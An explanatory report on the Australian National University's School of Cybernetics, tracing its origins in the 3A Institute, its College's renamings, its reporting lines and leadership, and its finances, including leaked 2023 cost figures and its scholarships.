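# The ANU School of Cybernetics and its College: names, reporting lines, building and money

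## What the official record says about the School and the College's changing name

The School of Cybernetics is a small school of the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. Its staff study and teach how to design, run and regulate systems in which technology, people and the natural environment affect one another, including systems built on artificial intelligence (AI). Since January 2025 the School has belonged to the College of Systems and Society (CSS), one of the university's six Colleges. *Australia's national university*, the College's online account of its history, lists five other units in the College: the School of Computing, the School of Engineering, the Fenner School of Environment and Society, the Mathematical Sciences Institute and the Australian National Centre for the Public Awareness of Science.

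The College has changed its name twice since 2022. It was the College of Engineering and Computer Science (CECS) until October of that year, then the College of Engineering, Computing and Cybernetics (CECC) for a little over two years. The School had existed for almost two years when the College became CECC, and it kept its name when the College changed its name again.

| Period | Name of the College | Schools, centres and institutes in it |
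|---|---|---|
| 2006 to October 2022 | Engineering and Computer Science (CECS) | Seven at the start of 2020, three from early 2021 |
| October 2022 to December 2024 | Engineering, Computing and Cybernetics (CECC) | Three |
| Since January 2025 | Systems and Society (CSS) | Six |

### The tiers of the university

ANU has three tiers. At the top is the university itself, with a governing Council and a Vice-Chancellor who runs it. Below that are the Colleges, each under a Dean, and within the Colleges are the Schools, each with a Director who reports to the Dean. Some units on the School tier are called centres or institutes. ANU's *VC's student update* (2024) puts the number of units on the School tier at 42. They are very unevenly spread. According to ANU's *Permanent Cost Base Reduction Plans* (2024), a paper for Council, the College of Arts and Social Sciences then had 18 units, CECC had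 three and the College of Law had one. A College also has shared administrative staff, who in CSS form the Professional Services Group. In July 2024 ANU moved 127 staff in human resources, finance and information technology from the Colleges' control to central divisions.

### What cybernetics means at ANU

In *What is cybernetics?*, the ANU School of Cybernetics defines its subject as the science of how control and communication work in complex systems, whether these are governments, ecosystems, computers or human bodies. The field grew out of twentieth-century conversations among engineers, biologists, anthropologists, psychologists and others about how a system steers towards a goal. Its basic idea is feedback, in which each action changes the conditions for the next. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. ANU uses the word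 to cover more than machine control. Genevieve Bell, the anthropologist who founded the School, told the reporter Brandon How in *Cybernetics and the future of policy* that the systems worth studying always include the human, the ecological and the technical. Her colleague Katherine Daniell has applied the approach to the steam engine, the overland telegraph line and Aboriginal fish traps.

The School teaches mainly postgraduates. At its formal launch in 2022, it offered a Master of Applied Cybernetics, a PhD that admits students as a group, and short courses for organisations and individuals, according to OpenGov Asia. In its review of the year, *2022* (2022), the School counted fourteen new Master's students, with backgrounds ranging from music to public policy and robotics. A pilot "bootcamp" drew 69 senior partners of the accounting firm KPMG. The School's researchers study robots, voice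 assistants and autonomous systems in settings such as farming, marine science and the creative industries. Some of the work directly concerns AI safety. For example, ANU's research portal lists a June 2026 conference paper that analyses the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks from its models.

### From institute to School, 2017 to 2021

Engineering and computing at ANU are older than the College. ANU taught its first computer science courses in 1971 and appointed its first Professor of Engineering in 1981. In 2004 it merged a research school and a teaching faculty into one institute, which then became CECS. The College's history dates that last step to 2005 in its text and 2006 in its timeline. 2006 is better supported, because the 2024 Council paper also dates the first ANU Colleges to that year.

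The School of Cybernetics began as the Autonomy, Agency and Assurance Innovation Institute, or 3A Institute (3Ai). ANU founded it in September 2017 with Data61, the data research arm of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Bell came from the chip maker Intel to lead it. Technology Decisions' *Institute part of ANU's 10-year tech plan* describes the institute as part of a ten-year effort to strengthen engineering and computer science at the university. The institute's task was to establish a new branch of engineering that would bring AI into wide use safely, sustainably and responsibly. It was the first of three "innovation institutes". The College conceived these as start-ups with a limited life and did not yet plan a permanent school.

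The institute was part of Reimagine, a larger investment programme that Council approved in December 2018. Reimagine was to give the College an extra A$350 million over 15 years to hire staff, widen its teaching and research, and work more with outside partners. The College justified the programme by citing the growing importance of engineering and computing to Australia and ANU's past underinvestment in them.

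Reimagine produced a complicated structure of seven units. Two large research schools did most of the teaching. The College renamed the engineering one and, at the same time, announced a new school for aerospace, mechanical and environmental engineering. Its Dean, Elanor Huntington, called this step pivotal in the ANU College of Engineering and Computer Science's *ANU engineering school continue proud traditions under new name*. A school of design engineering followed, at least formally, and the three institutes made up the rest. The College's *Managing Change Proposal* (2020) describes each unit frankly, and the table below compares that account with what became of them.

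| Unit | Condition in October 2020 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Research School of Electrical, Energy and Materials Engineering | Falling student numbers, rising costs | Core of the School of Engineering, without its materials engineering |
| Research School of Computer Science | Student numbers growing much faster than staff | Core of the School of Computing |
| Research School of Aerospace, Mechanical and Environmental Engineering | Start-up phase, no Director, no income | Aerospace and environmental work moved to the School of Engineering |
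| Research School of Design Engineering | No staff | Closure |
| 3A Institute | Second start-up phase, strong interest in its courses | Staff moved to the School of Cybernetics |
| Cyber Institute | Income too low for its costs | A "virtual" institute from July 2020 |
| Software Innovation Institute | Early stage, with several research contracts | Work continued inside the new schools |

Management wrote these judgements to support a restructure, but they are still useful for establishing the order of events. Reimagine had depended on several years of heavy spending before the new units covered their own costs, and the pandemic removed the money in the second year. Under the ANU Recovery Plan of 2020, the university had to close a gap of A$103 million a year. The College's recurrent budget for 2021 was A$53.3 million, about A$13 million less than promised under Reimagine. Four outside advisers,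 including the chair of CSIRO and Australia's Chief Defence Scientist, recommended radical rather than gradual change.

The ANU College of Engineering and Computer Science published its proposal on 15 October 2020, received 97 responses in a little over two weeks, and confirmed the result on 11 November in its *Change Implementation Plan* (2020). The plan replaced seven units with three schools: Computing, Engineering and Cybernetics. Each school was to concentrate on a few "activity clusters", areas that would combine teaching, research and outside work. Cybernetics had three clusters: the 3A Institute, systems, and design. The College still expected to come close to Reimagine's original goal by 2025, with three schools instead of four and fewer activities in each.

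The College's plan protected permanent academic jobs in Cybernetics while cutting them in Computing and Engineering. It gave the new School eight permanent academic posts, one more than the October proposal, against 15 in Computing and 19 in Engineering. It also closed up to eleven permanent academic posts across the College, six of them in Computing and five in Engineering, but none in the 3A Institute. The Institute's staff transferred directly to the new School, its director became the School's director, and the plan added senior posts to lead the work on systems and design. The College said it wanted to preserve the institutes' "hard-won capabilities", and ANU's leaders had asked it to keep investing in them. The figures leave out fixed-term and tenure-track staff, so they do not measure the full size of each school.

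The School of Cybernetics started in January 2021. In its review of 2022, the School called itself the first new School at ANU in more than 30 years. That claim holds only on a narrow reading of "new". The same plan had created the Schools of Computing and Engineering, though out of older units, and the College had set up two research schools under Reimagine shortly before. The School's other claim, to be the first school of cybernetics in Australia, does not depend on whether reorganised units count as new.

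ANU established the School at the start of 2021 and held the opening ceremony nearly two years later, so sources also differ on when it opened. The School gives January 2021 as its official opening, while How and OpenGov Asia describe an official opening or launch in late November 2022.

### The renaming of October 2022

In October 2022 CECS became CECC. The College said the new name would better reflect "the diversity of our disciplines". By then Bell was both Director of the School and interim Dean of the College.

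It is harder to establish who proposed the name and who approved it. ANU's Chancellor, Julie Bishop, publishes a summary, *Council News*, after each Council meeting. Neither the summary of the 29 July 2022 meeting (Bishop 2022) nor the issue of 7 October 2022 mentions a new name for the College. Council may still have made the decision, because both summaries are brief and describe other matters only in general terms. In 2024 the Vice-Chancellor asked Council to approve new College names, and ANU said then that a further change of name would need Council's endorsement. If the same rule applied in 2022, Council or someone acting for it approved the name CECC, but this is an inference from later practice.

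The old name, "Engineering and Computer Science", had suited a College built around one research school in each field. Since early 2021, however, the College had consisted of Schools of Engineering, Computing and Cybernetics, and the new name listed all three. It gave Cybernetics the same prominence as the other two, although that School had the fewest permanent academic posts in the 2020 plan.

The College added "Cybernetics" to its name in October 2022, more than five years after the institute began and nearly two years after the School did. No school opened, closed or moved with the change. The College kept the three schools set up under the 2020 plan, and the Council paper of September 2024 still lists only those three. The College did not redefine its purpose around cybernetics either. The ANU College of Engineering, Computing and Cybernetics' *CECC strategic intent 2024* (2024) gives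 that purpose as serving society through "transformational research and education", which would fit any of the College's names.

The School held its launch on 29 November 2022, a few weeks after the renaming. Bishop cut the ribbon. An exhibition of more than 100 pieces traced 50 years of computing and creativity, from early computer graphics and electronic music to an Emmy-winning virtual reality film.

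### The realignment of 2025 and Renew ANU

The CECC name ended as part of a much larger reorganisation. In September 2024 Bell, by then Vice-Chancellor, told Council that ANU faced a deficit of about A$202 million for the year, rather than the budgeted A$60 million. Student numbers had not grown as planned and costs had risen faster than income. ANU planned to cut recurring costs by A$250 million a year by the end of 2025, with A$100 million coming from salaries and A$150 million from other spending. It announced the programme as Renew ANU on 3 October 2024.

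The same Council paper proposed closing the College of Health and Medicine, which would reduce the number of Colleges from seven to six, and moving eight schools, centres and institutes. Three of the eight came to Bell's former College from the College of Science: the Fenner School, the Mathematical Sciences Institute and the science communication centre. Three Colleges would be renamed, with CECC becoming Systems and Society. The process for this change is documented, unlike the process in 2022. Council met by video on the morning of 23 September. That afternoon the University Secretary sent members the paper and asked them to say by nine o'clock on Friday whether they supported it. Two replies in favour came within forty minutes.

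ANU consulted its staff afterwards and received 257 submissions on the realignment. In its November implementation plan, ANU (2024) acknowledged a significant amount of comment on the College's new name. Critics thought that "Systems and Society" did not make clear that the College taught engineering or computing, and that it might mean little to prospective students. Others wanted mathematics in the name. Supporters found the name more forward-looking and more welcoming to the three incoming units. ANU's summary mentions no complaint about the loss of the word "cybernetics", perhaps because "systems" is close to the centre of what the School means by it.

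In a partial concession, the university proposed "Technology, Systems and Society" instead, subject to Council's agreement, and used that name throughout the tables of its plan. But the College opened in January 2025 as Systems and Society, the name in the original paper. The College's own history records this name without explaining why "Technology" was dropped.

The move changed the School of Cybernetics less than the College's new name suggests. The School stayed where it was, and three more units joined it, bringing the total to six. ANU described the realignment as a "lift and shift". Units changed Colleges with their staff and courses intact, and the incoming Directors reported to a new Dean. ANU said the realignment affected no jobs apart from those in the College of Health and Medicine and one managerial post in Law. *New dean appointed to lead the ANU College of Systems and Society*,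 in ANU Reporter, covers the later appointment of the computer scientist Aaron Quigley as Dean.

The financial case for Renew ANU has since come under serious criticism. The Australian National Audit Office examined the programme, and Times Higher Education reported in June 2026 that Council had accepted the audit's recommendations (*ANU council approved massive savings ‘without evidence of need’*). ANU undertook not to begin another major restructure without a "documented business case" that gave the reason and realistic alternatives. The same article reported that the university's accounts showed a surplus of A$117 million. That figure may not be comparable with the 2024 deficit forecast, which covered only the operating result.

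The auditors criticised the savings and the evidence for them, which does not show that grouping the six units together was a mistake. ANU also gave academic reasons for the grouping, chiefly that modern problems call for a whole-systems approach. But the savings and the new Colleges went to Council in the same paper, and Bell presented the realignment there as a way to make the university financially sustainable, so the case for the present College rested partly on the argument the auditors criticised.

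Some ANU web pages still use the College's 2022 name, which it dropped at the end of 2024. One is the page for executive short courses, titled *College of Engineering, Computing and Cybernetics*. Another is the School's profile on the research portal, although ANU has kept adding to the lists below the profile's description. They include a keynote at a digital sovereignty forum on 18 November 2026 and a contribution to a conference on 26 November. These entries are good evidence that the School was active under its own name in late 2026, but the description above them is out of date, and anyone who relies on it will get the College's name wrong.

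## What staff lists and job advertisements show about reporting lines, sister schools and building

Job advertisements are the clearest source on the School of Cybernetics' reporting lines, because ANU uses them to tell applicants who they would report to. Staff lists and announcements name the people in those posts.

### From the Director to the Council

ANU (2024) advertised for a Director of the School of Engineering who would report to the Dean and belong to the College Executive Committee. The Director would lead the School's research, teaching and outside work, argue for its interests, and work with other senior staff towards the aims of the College and the university. The advertisement covers only Engineering. The Director of Cybernetics very probably also reports to the Dean, but this is an inference from the 2020 plan, which set up both schools in the same form, and from the fact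 that both Directors sit on the College's executive.

The Dean's reporting line has firmer support. ANU stated in its 2025 advertisement for the Dean of CSS that the Dean reports to the Provost and Senior Vice-President and is a member of the University Leadership Group. The Provost presumably reports to the Vice-Chancellor, whose full title is Vice-Chancellor and President, but the only evidence for this is their titles. Council appoints the Vice-Chancellor after a selection process that the Chancellor manages, as ANU explained when it announced Genevieve Bell's appointment to the post.

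There are three reporting links between the Director of Cybernetics and the Vice-Chancellor, but only the one from Dean to Provost is stated directly in a source. In May 2026 the line ran from the School's Director, Katherine Daniell, to the Dean, Aaron Quigley, then to the Provost and then to the interim Vice-Chancellor, Rebekah Brown. ANU announced that month, in *Professor Joan Leach appointed Acting Provost and Senior Vice-President* (2026), that Leach would move from the education portfolio to become Acting Provost.

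The three older schools have equal standing on the College's executive, at least formally. ANU College of Systems and Society lists eleven members of the executive. Stephen Eggins chairs it as interim Dean. Antony Hosking sits on it as Director of Computing, Nick Barnes as Director of Engineering and Daniell as Director of Cybernetics. The other members are a general manager, an executive officer, a representative of early-career academics, and four Associate Deans, one each for education, research students, outside engagement and research, and diversity.

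The list has no date. It appears on the new College's website but omits the Directors of the three units that joined in January 2025, so it probably shows the executive around the time of the changeover. It is good evidence that Cybernetics had the same rank as Computing and Engineering, but it doesn't show their relative size, because a Director has one seat regardless of the School's size.

### Who has held the posts

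Since the School opened, only two people have directed it for any length of time, while the College has had five Deans. Some dates below are approximate because ANU's announcements do not always give the month a term began or ended.

| Period | Director of the School | Dean of the College |
|---|---|---|
| From January 2021 | Genevieve Bell | Elanor Huntington |
| To September 2022 | Genevieve Bell | Nick Birbilis (interim) |
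| About September to December 2022 | Genevieve Bell | Genevieve Bell (interim) |
| 2023 | Genevieve Bell | Stephen Eggins (interim) |
| January to March 2024 | An acting Director | Stephen Eggins (interim) |
| March 2024 to December 2025 | Katherine Daniell | Stephen Eggins (interim) |
| Since January 2026 | Katherine Daniell | Aaron Quigley |

The College was slow to replace Huntington. CSIRO (2021) announced in September of that year that she was joining its executive team. The recruitment firm Fisher Leadership then advertised for a successor in *Dean, ANU College of Engineering and Computer Science*, with applications closing on 4 March 2022. Birbilis was filling in by then or soon afterwards, and he left for Deakin University in September, according to Campus Morning Mail's *Appointments, achievements*. Bell and then Eggins followed him as interim Deans, with Eggins serving three years.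 ANU advertised again in 2025, and Quigley took up the post in January 2026, as ANU Reporter had announced. The College therefore changed its name twice under interim Deans. Quigley had been Science and Deputy Director at Data61, the part of CSIRO that had helped to found the 3A Institute.

Bell was Director of the School from 2021 to 2023 and left to become Vice-Chancellor in January 2024. An acting Director held the post until 25 March, when Daniell began a two-year term. Daniell had been at the 3A Institute since its early days and had convened the Master of Applied Cybernetics from 2019 to 2022. Her title varies in ANU's announcements. ANU School of Cybernetics' *School of Cybernetics announces new Director* (2024) uses "Director", but *6 months in the Director's chair* (2024), an interview the School published that September, uses both "Director" and "Interim Director". ANU College of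 Engineering, Computing & Cybernetics also used both titles in a single social media post.

Daniell's two-year term as director was due to end in March 2026. The School still called her its director on 4 September 2026, in a notice of her election to an international systems research role, which implies that ANU had extended her term or reappointed her. The School's Deputy Director, Matthew Holt, is the contact for applicants in a 2026 job advertisement.

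Bell resigned as Vice-Chancellor on 11 September 2025. In her statement, which Bishop (2025) circulated in *Message from the Chancellor*, she said she would take leave and then return to the School as a Distinguished Professor. That is a senior academic post without the Director's authority. In April 2026 ANU said she held the professorship and was on study leave.

### Bell's two posts in 2022

For a few months in 2022 Bell was both Director of the School and interim Dean of the College, although the Dean normally supervises the Director. She took on the College at the request of Brian Schmidt, then Vice-Chancellor. In his report on the School's launch in late November, How gave her both titles. The overlap probably lasted about four months, since Birbilis left in September and Eggins's three-year term must have begun around the turn of the year.

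The arrangement matters because a Director argues for one school, while a Dean has to weigh that school's requests against those of the others and judge how well its Director is doing. In the 2020 restructure, for example, when it was unclear whether an academic's work fitted one of the new schools, the ANU College of Engineering and Computer Science set up an expert panel chaired by that school's incoming Director. The panel had two to five professors from outside the College, at least two of them from outside ANU, and made a recommendation to the Dean. If the same person had held both posts, she would have both chaired the panel and received its recommendation.

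Ordinary ways to deal with this overlap include having the Provost or another Dean take over decisions about the School, or having its deputy run it for the time being. The 2020 plan had included a professor as deputy director. Neither How nor ANU's later account of Bell's career mentions any such step. This is weak evidence that none was taken, because neither was written to describe how the College was governed. A short interim appointment is also a common way to fill a gap, and the Vice-Chancellor made the request, so the university's leadership knew about the overlap from the start.

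As Vice-Chancellor, Bell no longer supervised the School directly, because the Dean and the Provost stood between her and its new Director. Some decisions about the School's staff bypass the Dean. Promotions to full professor, for example, go to a central university committee. In 2026 ANU suspended Bell over allegations that included overruling this committee in June 2024 in favour of a member of the School, according to the student newspaper Woroni, citing *The Saturday Paper*. Bell did not respond to *The Saturday Paper*'s request for comment. The independent investigator, a former Vice-Chancellor of Deakin University, found the three allegations unsubstantiated on 25 March 2026, and ANU reinstated Bell the next day, as Future Campus reported in *The Week That Was* (2026).

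### How the three schools compare

The College's statement of strategic intent for 2024 gives each school its own purpose. The table lists these purposes alongside the activity clusters and taught programmes in the 2020 plan. The plan does not assign programmes to schools, so the last column matches them to schools by title.

| School | Purpose in 2024 | Clusters with permanent academic posts, 2020 plan | Taught programmes kept in the 2020 plan |
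|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Advance computing to solve national and global problems | Computing foundations; computational science; intelligent systems; data science and analytics | 13, from a diploma to master's degrees |
| Engineering | Develop engineers, researchers and "systems thinkers" and expand national capability | Aerospace; electrical; mechatronics; environmental | Four: a bachelor's degree and three master's degrees |
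| Cybernetics | Establish cybernetics as a tool for navigating major changes in society | 3A Institute; systems; design | Two: a graduate diploma and a master's degree |

Computing and Engineering are established fields with their own professions, and their schools set out to advance them or train people for them. The School of Cybernetics still has to establish its field. ANU College of Engineering, Computing and Cybernetics expected it to do this by building skills, developing policy and finding "safe, sustainable and responsible approaches to new systems". This wording is close to the 3A Institute's original task, but covers new systems in general, not only AI. By September 2024, Daniell thought the School was moving from explaining what cybernetics is to showing how people can use it.

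The School of Cybernetics overlaps with its sister schools in subject matter more than their names suggest. Engineering also aims to produce systems thinkers, and ANU's 2024 advertisement for that school's Director describes systems engineering as the distinctive feature of its degrees. ANU's research portal presents the Cybernetics programmes as an extension of existing strengths in computer science and engineering. The programmes add design ethnography (the close observation of how people live with and use technology), philosophy, history, business strategy and critical studies of science. The School of Cybernetics therefore differs from the others more in its mix of disciplines than in its interest in systems.

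The School also teaches different people from Computing and Engineering, which both recruit school leavers. The 2020 list has no bachelor's degree in cybernetics, and the School puts much of its effort into short courses instead. ANU's *Program Manager; LX Convenor*, a 2026 advertisement for a post covering parental leave, lists the main duty as turning the School's research into short courses for leaders in government and industry. In the 2020 restructure, the College closed one degree in software engineering, two master's degrees in engineering and three engineering majors, but kept both cybernetics programmes.

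#### Clusters and hierarchy

Early advertisements presented the School as a new kind of workplace. *Activity Cluster Lead, Design*, an ANU advertisement that closed in March 2021, promised a structure of "intersecting clusters, rather than hierarchies". Applicants could come from careers outside universities and had to explain their connection to cybernetics in one page, a picture or a two-minute recording.

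The 2020 plan organised all three schools into clusters, however, and the College wanted people everywhere to work across clusters and schools. Cybernetics also kept the usual ranks, with a Director, a deputy and a lead for each new cluster. The design post was at Level E, the grade of a full professor. The plan added managers for operations, outside engagement and strategic services. The promise is better read as describing the intended culture than the formal structure. Daniell used similar language in 2024, when she described the School as "leading from everywhere".

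The small number of permanent staff probably did more than the cluster model to keep the structure flat. The plan gave the 3A Institute cluster three permanent academic posts, systems two and design only one, for the lead. Electrical engineering had nine. The design post seems to have taken time to fill, because the School still described its design lead as interim in an October 2022 notice.

The School took in the 3A Institute, as the 2021 advertisement had said it would. Under the 2020 plan Bell's title was to be "Director, Cybernetics and 3Ai Institute", and How reported in November 2022 that the institute sat within the School. The institute has since become less prominent in recruitment. ANU's advertisement *Academic Level A/B/C, School of Cybernetics*, which closed in January 2023, presented the institute as the foundation on which the School would build. The 2026 advertisement describes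 the School without mentioning the institute. These two advertisements don't show whether the institute still exists as a separate cluster, but they suggest that ANU now expects applicants to know the School by its own name.

### Shared services, staff and teaching

All the schools rely on the College's Professional Services Group. In 2020 the College planned for 48 permanent posts in the group, six times the number of permanent academics in Cybernetics. Its teams covered student services, academic administration, industry contracts and grants, marketing, human resources, finance, and buildings and equipment. The College reorganised these teams between December 2020 and March 2021 and expected to lose up to five permanent posts. The group probably covers fewer functions now, because ANU moved staff in human resources, finance and information technology to its central divisions in July 2024.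 The job advertisements otherwise describe the same role, supporting three schools in 2022 and six units in 2026.

A central group suits a small school, which could hardly employ its own specialists in grants or student visas. But each school also has some professional staff of its own. Computing has technicians for its computer laboratories, Engineering has workshop and laboratory staff, and Cybernetics has people who run its short courses and partnerships. Staff in a school can also report to the central group. The 2020 plan placed the College's health and safety manager in the School of Engineering, but had that person report to the manager of buildings and equipment in the Professional Services Group.

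Academic staff can change schools without leaving the College. Ben Swift, a computer scientist and musician who had worked in computing at ANU since 2013, moved to Cybernetics in July 2021. In *Moving to the School of Cybernetics* (2021), he wrote that he would keep supervising his current students until they finished their projects. Two courses he had designed would stay in Computing with other lecturers, and he gave up a computer graphics course he had been due to take over. A creative computing course for secondary school students would continue as planned because it was a priority for the whole College.

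There is less evidence of joint teaching between the schools. During the 2020 consultation, staff argued for themes that would cut across the College, including design and systems. The College said it supported such work and put off new proposals until 2021. Design and systems meanwhile became clusters within one school, Cybernetics. Daniell's appointments are a better-documented link between schools. She is also a professor in the Fenner School of Environment and Society, according to her staff profile, *Professor Katherine Daniell*, and both appointments came under the same Dean when Fenner joined the College in January 2025.

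### The Birch Building

The School is based in the Birch Building on the ANU campus. In May 2021, Swift expected it to be based there, and told his students that from July they might meet him in a different building. Daniell's staff profile, from her time as Director, also lists the Birch Building as her location.

On 18 November 2022, eleven days before its formal launch, the ANU School of Cybernetics announced that the refurbishment of its building had won two national honours at that year's Australian Architecture Awards, one for educational architecture and one for heritage. The heritage award indicates that the architects adapted an older building of some merit.

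## What the financial figures show about who pays for the School

ANU pays most of the School of Cybernetics' costs out of its general revenue. In 2023 the School earned A$258,000 and cost about A$6.7 million, so its own income covered about 4% of its costs. The journalist Julie Hare published the income and cost figures in 2026 in *Inside cybernetics, ANU-style*, using confidential university slides. The figures cover only one year, but they are the best evidence on the School's total income and spending. Fee schedules, scholarship rules and company announcements add some detail.

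| Source of money | Amount on record | Date |
|---|---|---|
| University funds | About A$6.4 million, the gap between income and costs | 2023 |
| Reimagine | A$350 million over 15 years, for the whole College | Approved 2018 |
| Data61 and company partners | Names of partners, but no sums | From 2017 |
| Master's fees | A$39,925 (domestic) or A$57,640 (international) a year, before scholarships | 2027 |
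| Short courses | A$2,310 a place | 2025 |
| Research grants and gifts | Less than A$258,000 between them | 2023 |

### Income and scholarships

University money supported the 3A Institute from the start. Technology Decisions reported that Genevieve Bell was the first of five appointments under a Vice-Chancellor's scheme for entrepreneurial fellows. The institute then received part of the Reimagine funding, but ANU announced that funding as a total for the College, so the institute's share is unclear.

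In slides for a staff meeting on its finances, ANU (2024) listed tuition fees, research, gifts and commercial work as sources of its general revenue. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) calculated that federal grants made up 41.7% of ANU's income in 2024 and student fees 29.2%. Taxpayers and students in other parts of the university therefore probably pay for much of what the School does.

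#### Company partners

In 2018 KPMG, the bank Macquarie and Microsoft joined Data61 as partners of the institute, according to iTnews' *Microsoft, Macquarie Group and KPMG throw weight behind AI institute*. Bell (2019), in *Reflecting on 2 years of the 3A Institute*, called the three companies sponsors of the first master's programme. The institute wanted to pay for every student in the first class because the programme was new and experimental. The companies helped pay for the students, suggested topics for them to explore and gave them contacts in industry, according to 3A Institute's *How do you teach a new branch of engineering into existence?* (2020).

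Microsoft stayed for a second year. Its article *3A Institute charts path to responsible, ethical AI at scale* reports that ANU's Vice-Chancellor, Brian Schmidt, had promised to match the company's contribution, but does not give the amount. For a rough sense of scale, all 16 students in the first year had tax-free scholarships of A$50,000, according to a whistleblower whose figures Woroni repeated from the *Australian Financial Review*. That comes to A$800,000 if each student received the sum once. It is unclear how the companies and the university divided the cost.

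#### Fees

The master's programme takes a year of full-time study. The table gives the yearly fees from ANU for 2021, from the School's *Application Pack 2025* and *Application Pack 2026*, and from the School's website for 2027.

| Year | Domestic students | International students |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | A$35,180 | A$46,910 |
| 2025 | A$37,710 | A$53,370 |
| 2026 | A$39,925 | A$56,120 |
| 2027 | A$39,925 | A$57,640 |

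Some domestic students pay less. The School advertised Commonwealth supported places for 2025 and 2026. The federal government pays the university a subsidy for these places, and the student pays a set contribution, usually with a government loan. According to the ANAO, most domestic postgraduates in Australia are not eligible for them.

#### Scholarships

The School returns much of the fee money to its students. *School of Cybernetics Scholarship*, by the education agent IDP, lists 20 awards of A$34,000 a year, one for each place in the programme. Under ANU's *School of Cybernetics Scholarship* (2022), ANU considered everyone who met the criteria, without requiring an application, and recipients had to pay any remaining tuition fees. A domestic student with an A$34,000 award would have owed A$3,710 in 2025, and an international student A$19,370.

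It is uncertain how many students receive an award. Woroni reported that most did, while Hare called it a rumour that almost all did. ANU declined to give Hare the number or value of the awards and told her only that scholarships generally came from "industry and general revenue". The purpose of the award has changed. The first scholarships were meant to get an untested programme started, whereas ANU's *School of Cybernetics Scholarship* (2025) lists the aims as leadership skills and mentoring by prominent professionals.

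ANU asked Woroni to retract its article, but in January 2026 the newspaper's editors kept it online with amendments. They apologised for failing to put claims about scholarships, staff-to-student ratios and academic appointments in context. The amended version also omits a criticism of how many graduates stayed on at the School for further study. The article's financial figures have better support. The fees match the School's 2025 application pack, and IDP lists the same A$34,000 scholarship.

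The names of a few smaller awards suggest that donors pay for some of them, but the university may contribute too. ANU offers up to ten supplementary scholarships a year to doctoral students in honour of Florence Violet McKenzie, Australia's first female electrical engineer, according to its *Establishing a new intellectual agenda*, which invites supporters to get in touch. ANU also has one master's scholarship in her name, which it pays fortnightly, with up to A$5,000 for relocation. ANU's *The Bill Hickson & Engineers Australia Scholarship* (2025) is for people eligible to join the engineers' professional body, and IDP values an award with that requirement at A$34,000 a year. ANU's *School of Cybernetics Scholarship for Indigenous Students* (2025) describes an award that aims to remove barriers to taking part.

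#### Short courses, research and gifts

The 3A Institute began testing short courses in large Australian companies in 2019, using material from the master's programme. By 2025 the School was selling short courses to governments and businesses for A$2,310 each, according to Woroni. At that price, the School would need almost 2,800 enrolments a year to fill the 2023 gap, even if teaching the courses cost nothing.

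The School received little from research grants and gifts in 2023, if the leaked figures are complete. Hare describes the A$258,000 as the School's total revenue from fees, philanthropy and research. ANU keeps its recurrent funds in a separate ledger from other funds, so the total could omit project grants recorded outside the ledger that the slides drew on.

### The leaked figures for 2023

Hare published the 2023 figures in her newsletter, *The Hare Report*. They come from slides with tables of revenue, expenses and student numbers for each school. A person familiar with the tables told her that ANU had shared this "tool" with senior staff to show how much their schools cost or made. The slides are therefore management information, not audited accounts. Some of their calculations are inconsistent, which Hare's sources attributed mostly to rounding.

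| | Cybernetics | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | A$258,000 | A$60 million |
| Expenses | About A$6.69 million | A$35 million |
| Balance | −A$6.43 million | A$24 million |
| Equivalent full-time students | 28.2 | About 1,700 |
| Revenue per student | A$9,000 | A$36,000 |
| Expenses per student | A$237,000 | A$21,000 |
| Balance per student | −A$228,000 | A$15,000 |

Hare rounds the School's expenses to A$7 million. The more exact figure in the table is calculated from the margin on the slides, −2,494%. Margin is revenue minus expenses, divided by revenue, so a margin of −2,494% means that expenses were 25.94 times revenue. Revenue was A$258,000, which puts expenses at A$6.69 million. With 28.2 students, that is A$237,000 in expenses per student against A$9,000 in revenue, a gap of A$228,000. These results agree with the first figures in Hare's article.

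Later in the article, Hare puts the subsidy at A$238,000 per student, which does not fit the article's other figures. Even if expenses were exactly A$7 million, the gap would be A$239,000, so A$238,000 is probably a slip for A$228,000.

ANU's school-level accounts are a larger concern than the slip. The ANAO reported that in 2020 the university's ledgers for Colleges and schools were unreliable, and its seven ways of reporting its finances produced different results. ANU began to replace these with a single approach in 2022, the year before the leaked figures, but in December 2025 it still had no assurance that its new financial controls worked as intended. The exact numbers may be wrong, but the School would have needed about 26 times its reported revenue to break even, and ordinary accounting errors are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

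Scholarships explain only a small part of the gap. If all 28.2 students had paid the domestic fee for 2021, the School would have received about A$1 million, or 15% of its costs. The School's spending was also not unusually high for the size of its staff. According to other internal data that a whistleblower gave Hare, the School had the equivalent of 38 full-time staff in 2023, so it spent about A$176,000 per full-time post, compared with roughly A$310,000 in Computing. The main difference was that Cybernetics had fewer than two students per academic, while Computing had about 19.

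#### What the cost per student leaves out

Dividing a school's total expenses by its number of students treats all its spending as spending on teaching, but ANU academics also do research, supervise doctoral students and advise governments and companies. The same calculation for the whole university, using the ANAO's figures for 2025, gives about A$88,000 per student. Cybernetics cost 2.7 times as much per student as ANU as a whole, but more than 11 times as much as Computing. Computing is a harsh comparison for Cybernetics because it teaches an unusually large number of fee-paying students.

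The total of 28.2 students probably includes some on longer programmes, perhaps doctoral students, because the master's programme takes at most 20 students a year. The government gives universities block grants for research and research training, which depend partly on how many research students finish. Hare's list of revenue does not mention these grants or the subsidies for Commonwealth supported places. If the slides also omitted them, they understated the School's revenue.

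The expenses may also include a share of the university's central costs. According to the ANAO, ANU includes indirect costs such as space, the library and information technology when it calculates its margin on teaching. If the slides used a similar method, ANU would not save the whole A$6.69 million by closing the School, because it would still pay for much of the library and the buildings.

Start-up costs, such as paying for staff and course design before classes fill, are a weaker explanation for the gap by 2023. The 3A Institute had planned its master's programme as an experiment with four cohorts, and the fourth started in 2022. But the School was only in its third year in 2023, so some of its spending may still have been on setting up. Without figures for other years, we can't tell whether the gap was shrinking.

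### Cross-subsidy within the College

ANU sets budgets for Colleges, and each College divides its money among its schools. Before the pandemic, Colleges planned their spending around the revenue they earned, minus a contribution to central services. In 2020 ANU introduced a system that gives each College a fixed amount, which was still in place in December 2025, according to the ANAO. University staff told the auditors that the old system had the advantage of tying a College's plans, such as new courses, to the income they would bring.

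Under either system, a College can spend more on one school than that school earns. In 2023 the Cybernetics deficit equalled about 27% of the Computing surplus. Computing's fees help to fund the university, which then gives the College a fixed sum, so Computing pays nothing directly to Cybernetics. But it loses the chance to spend a larger share of that sum on its own staff and students. The School of Engineering faces the same trade-off, and the three units that joined the College in 2025 have faced it too.

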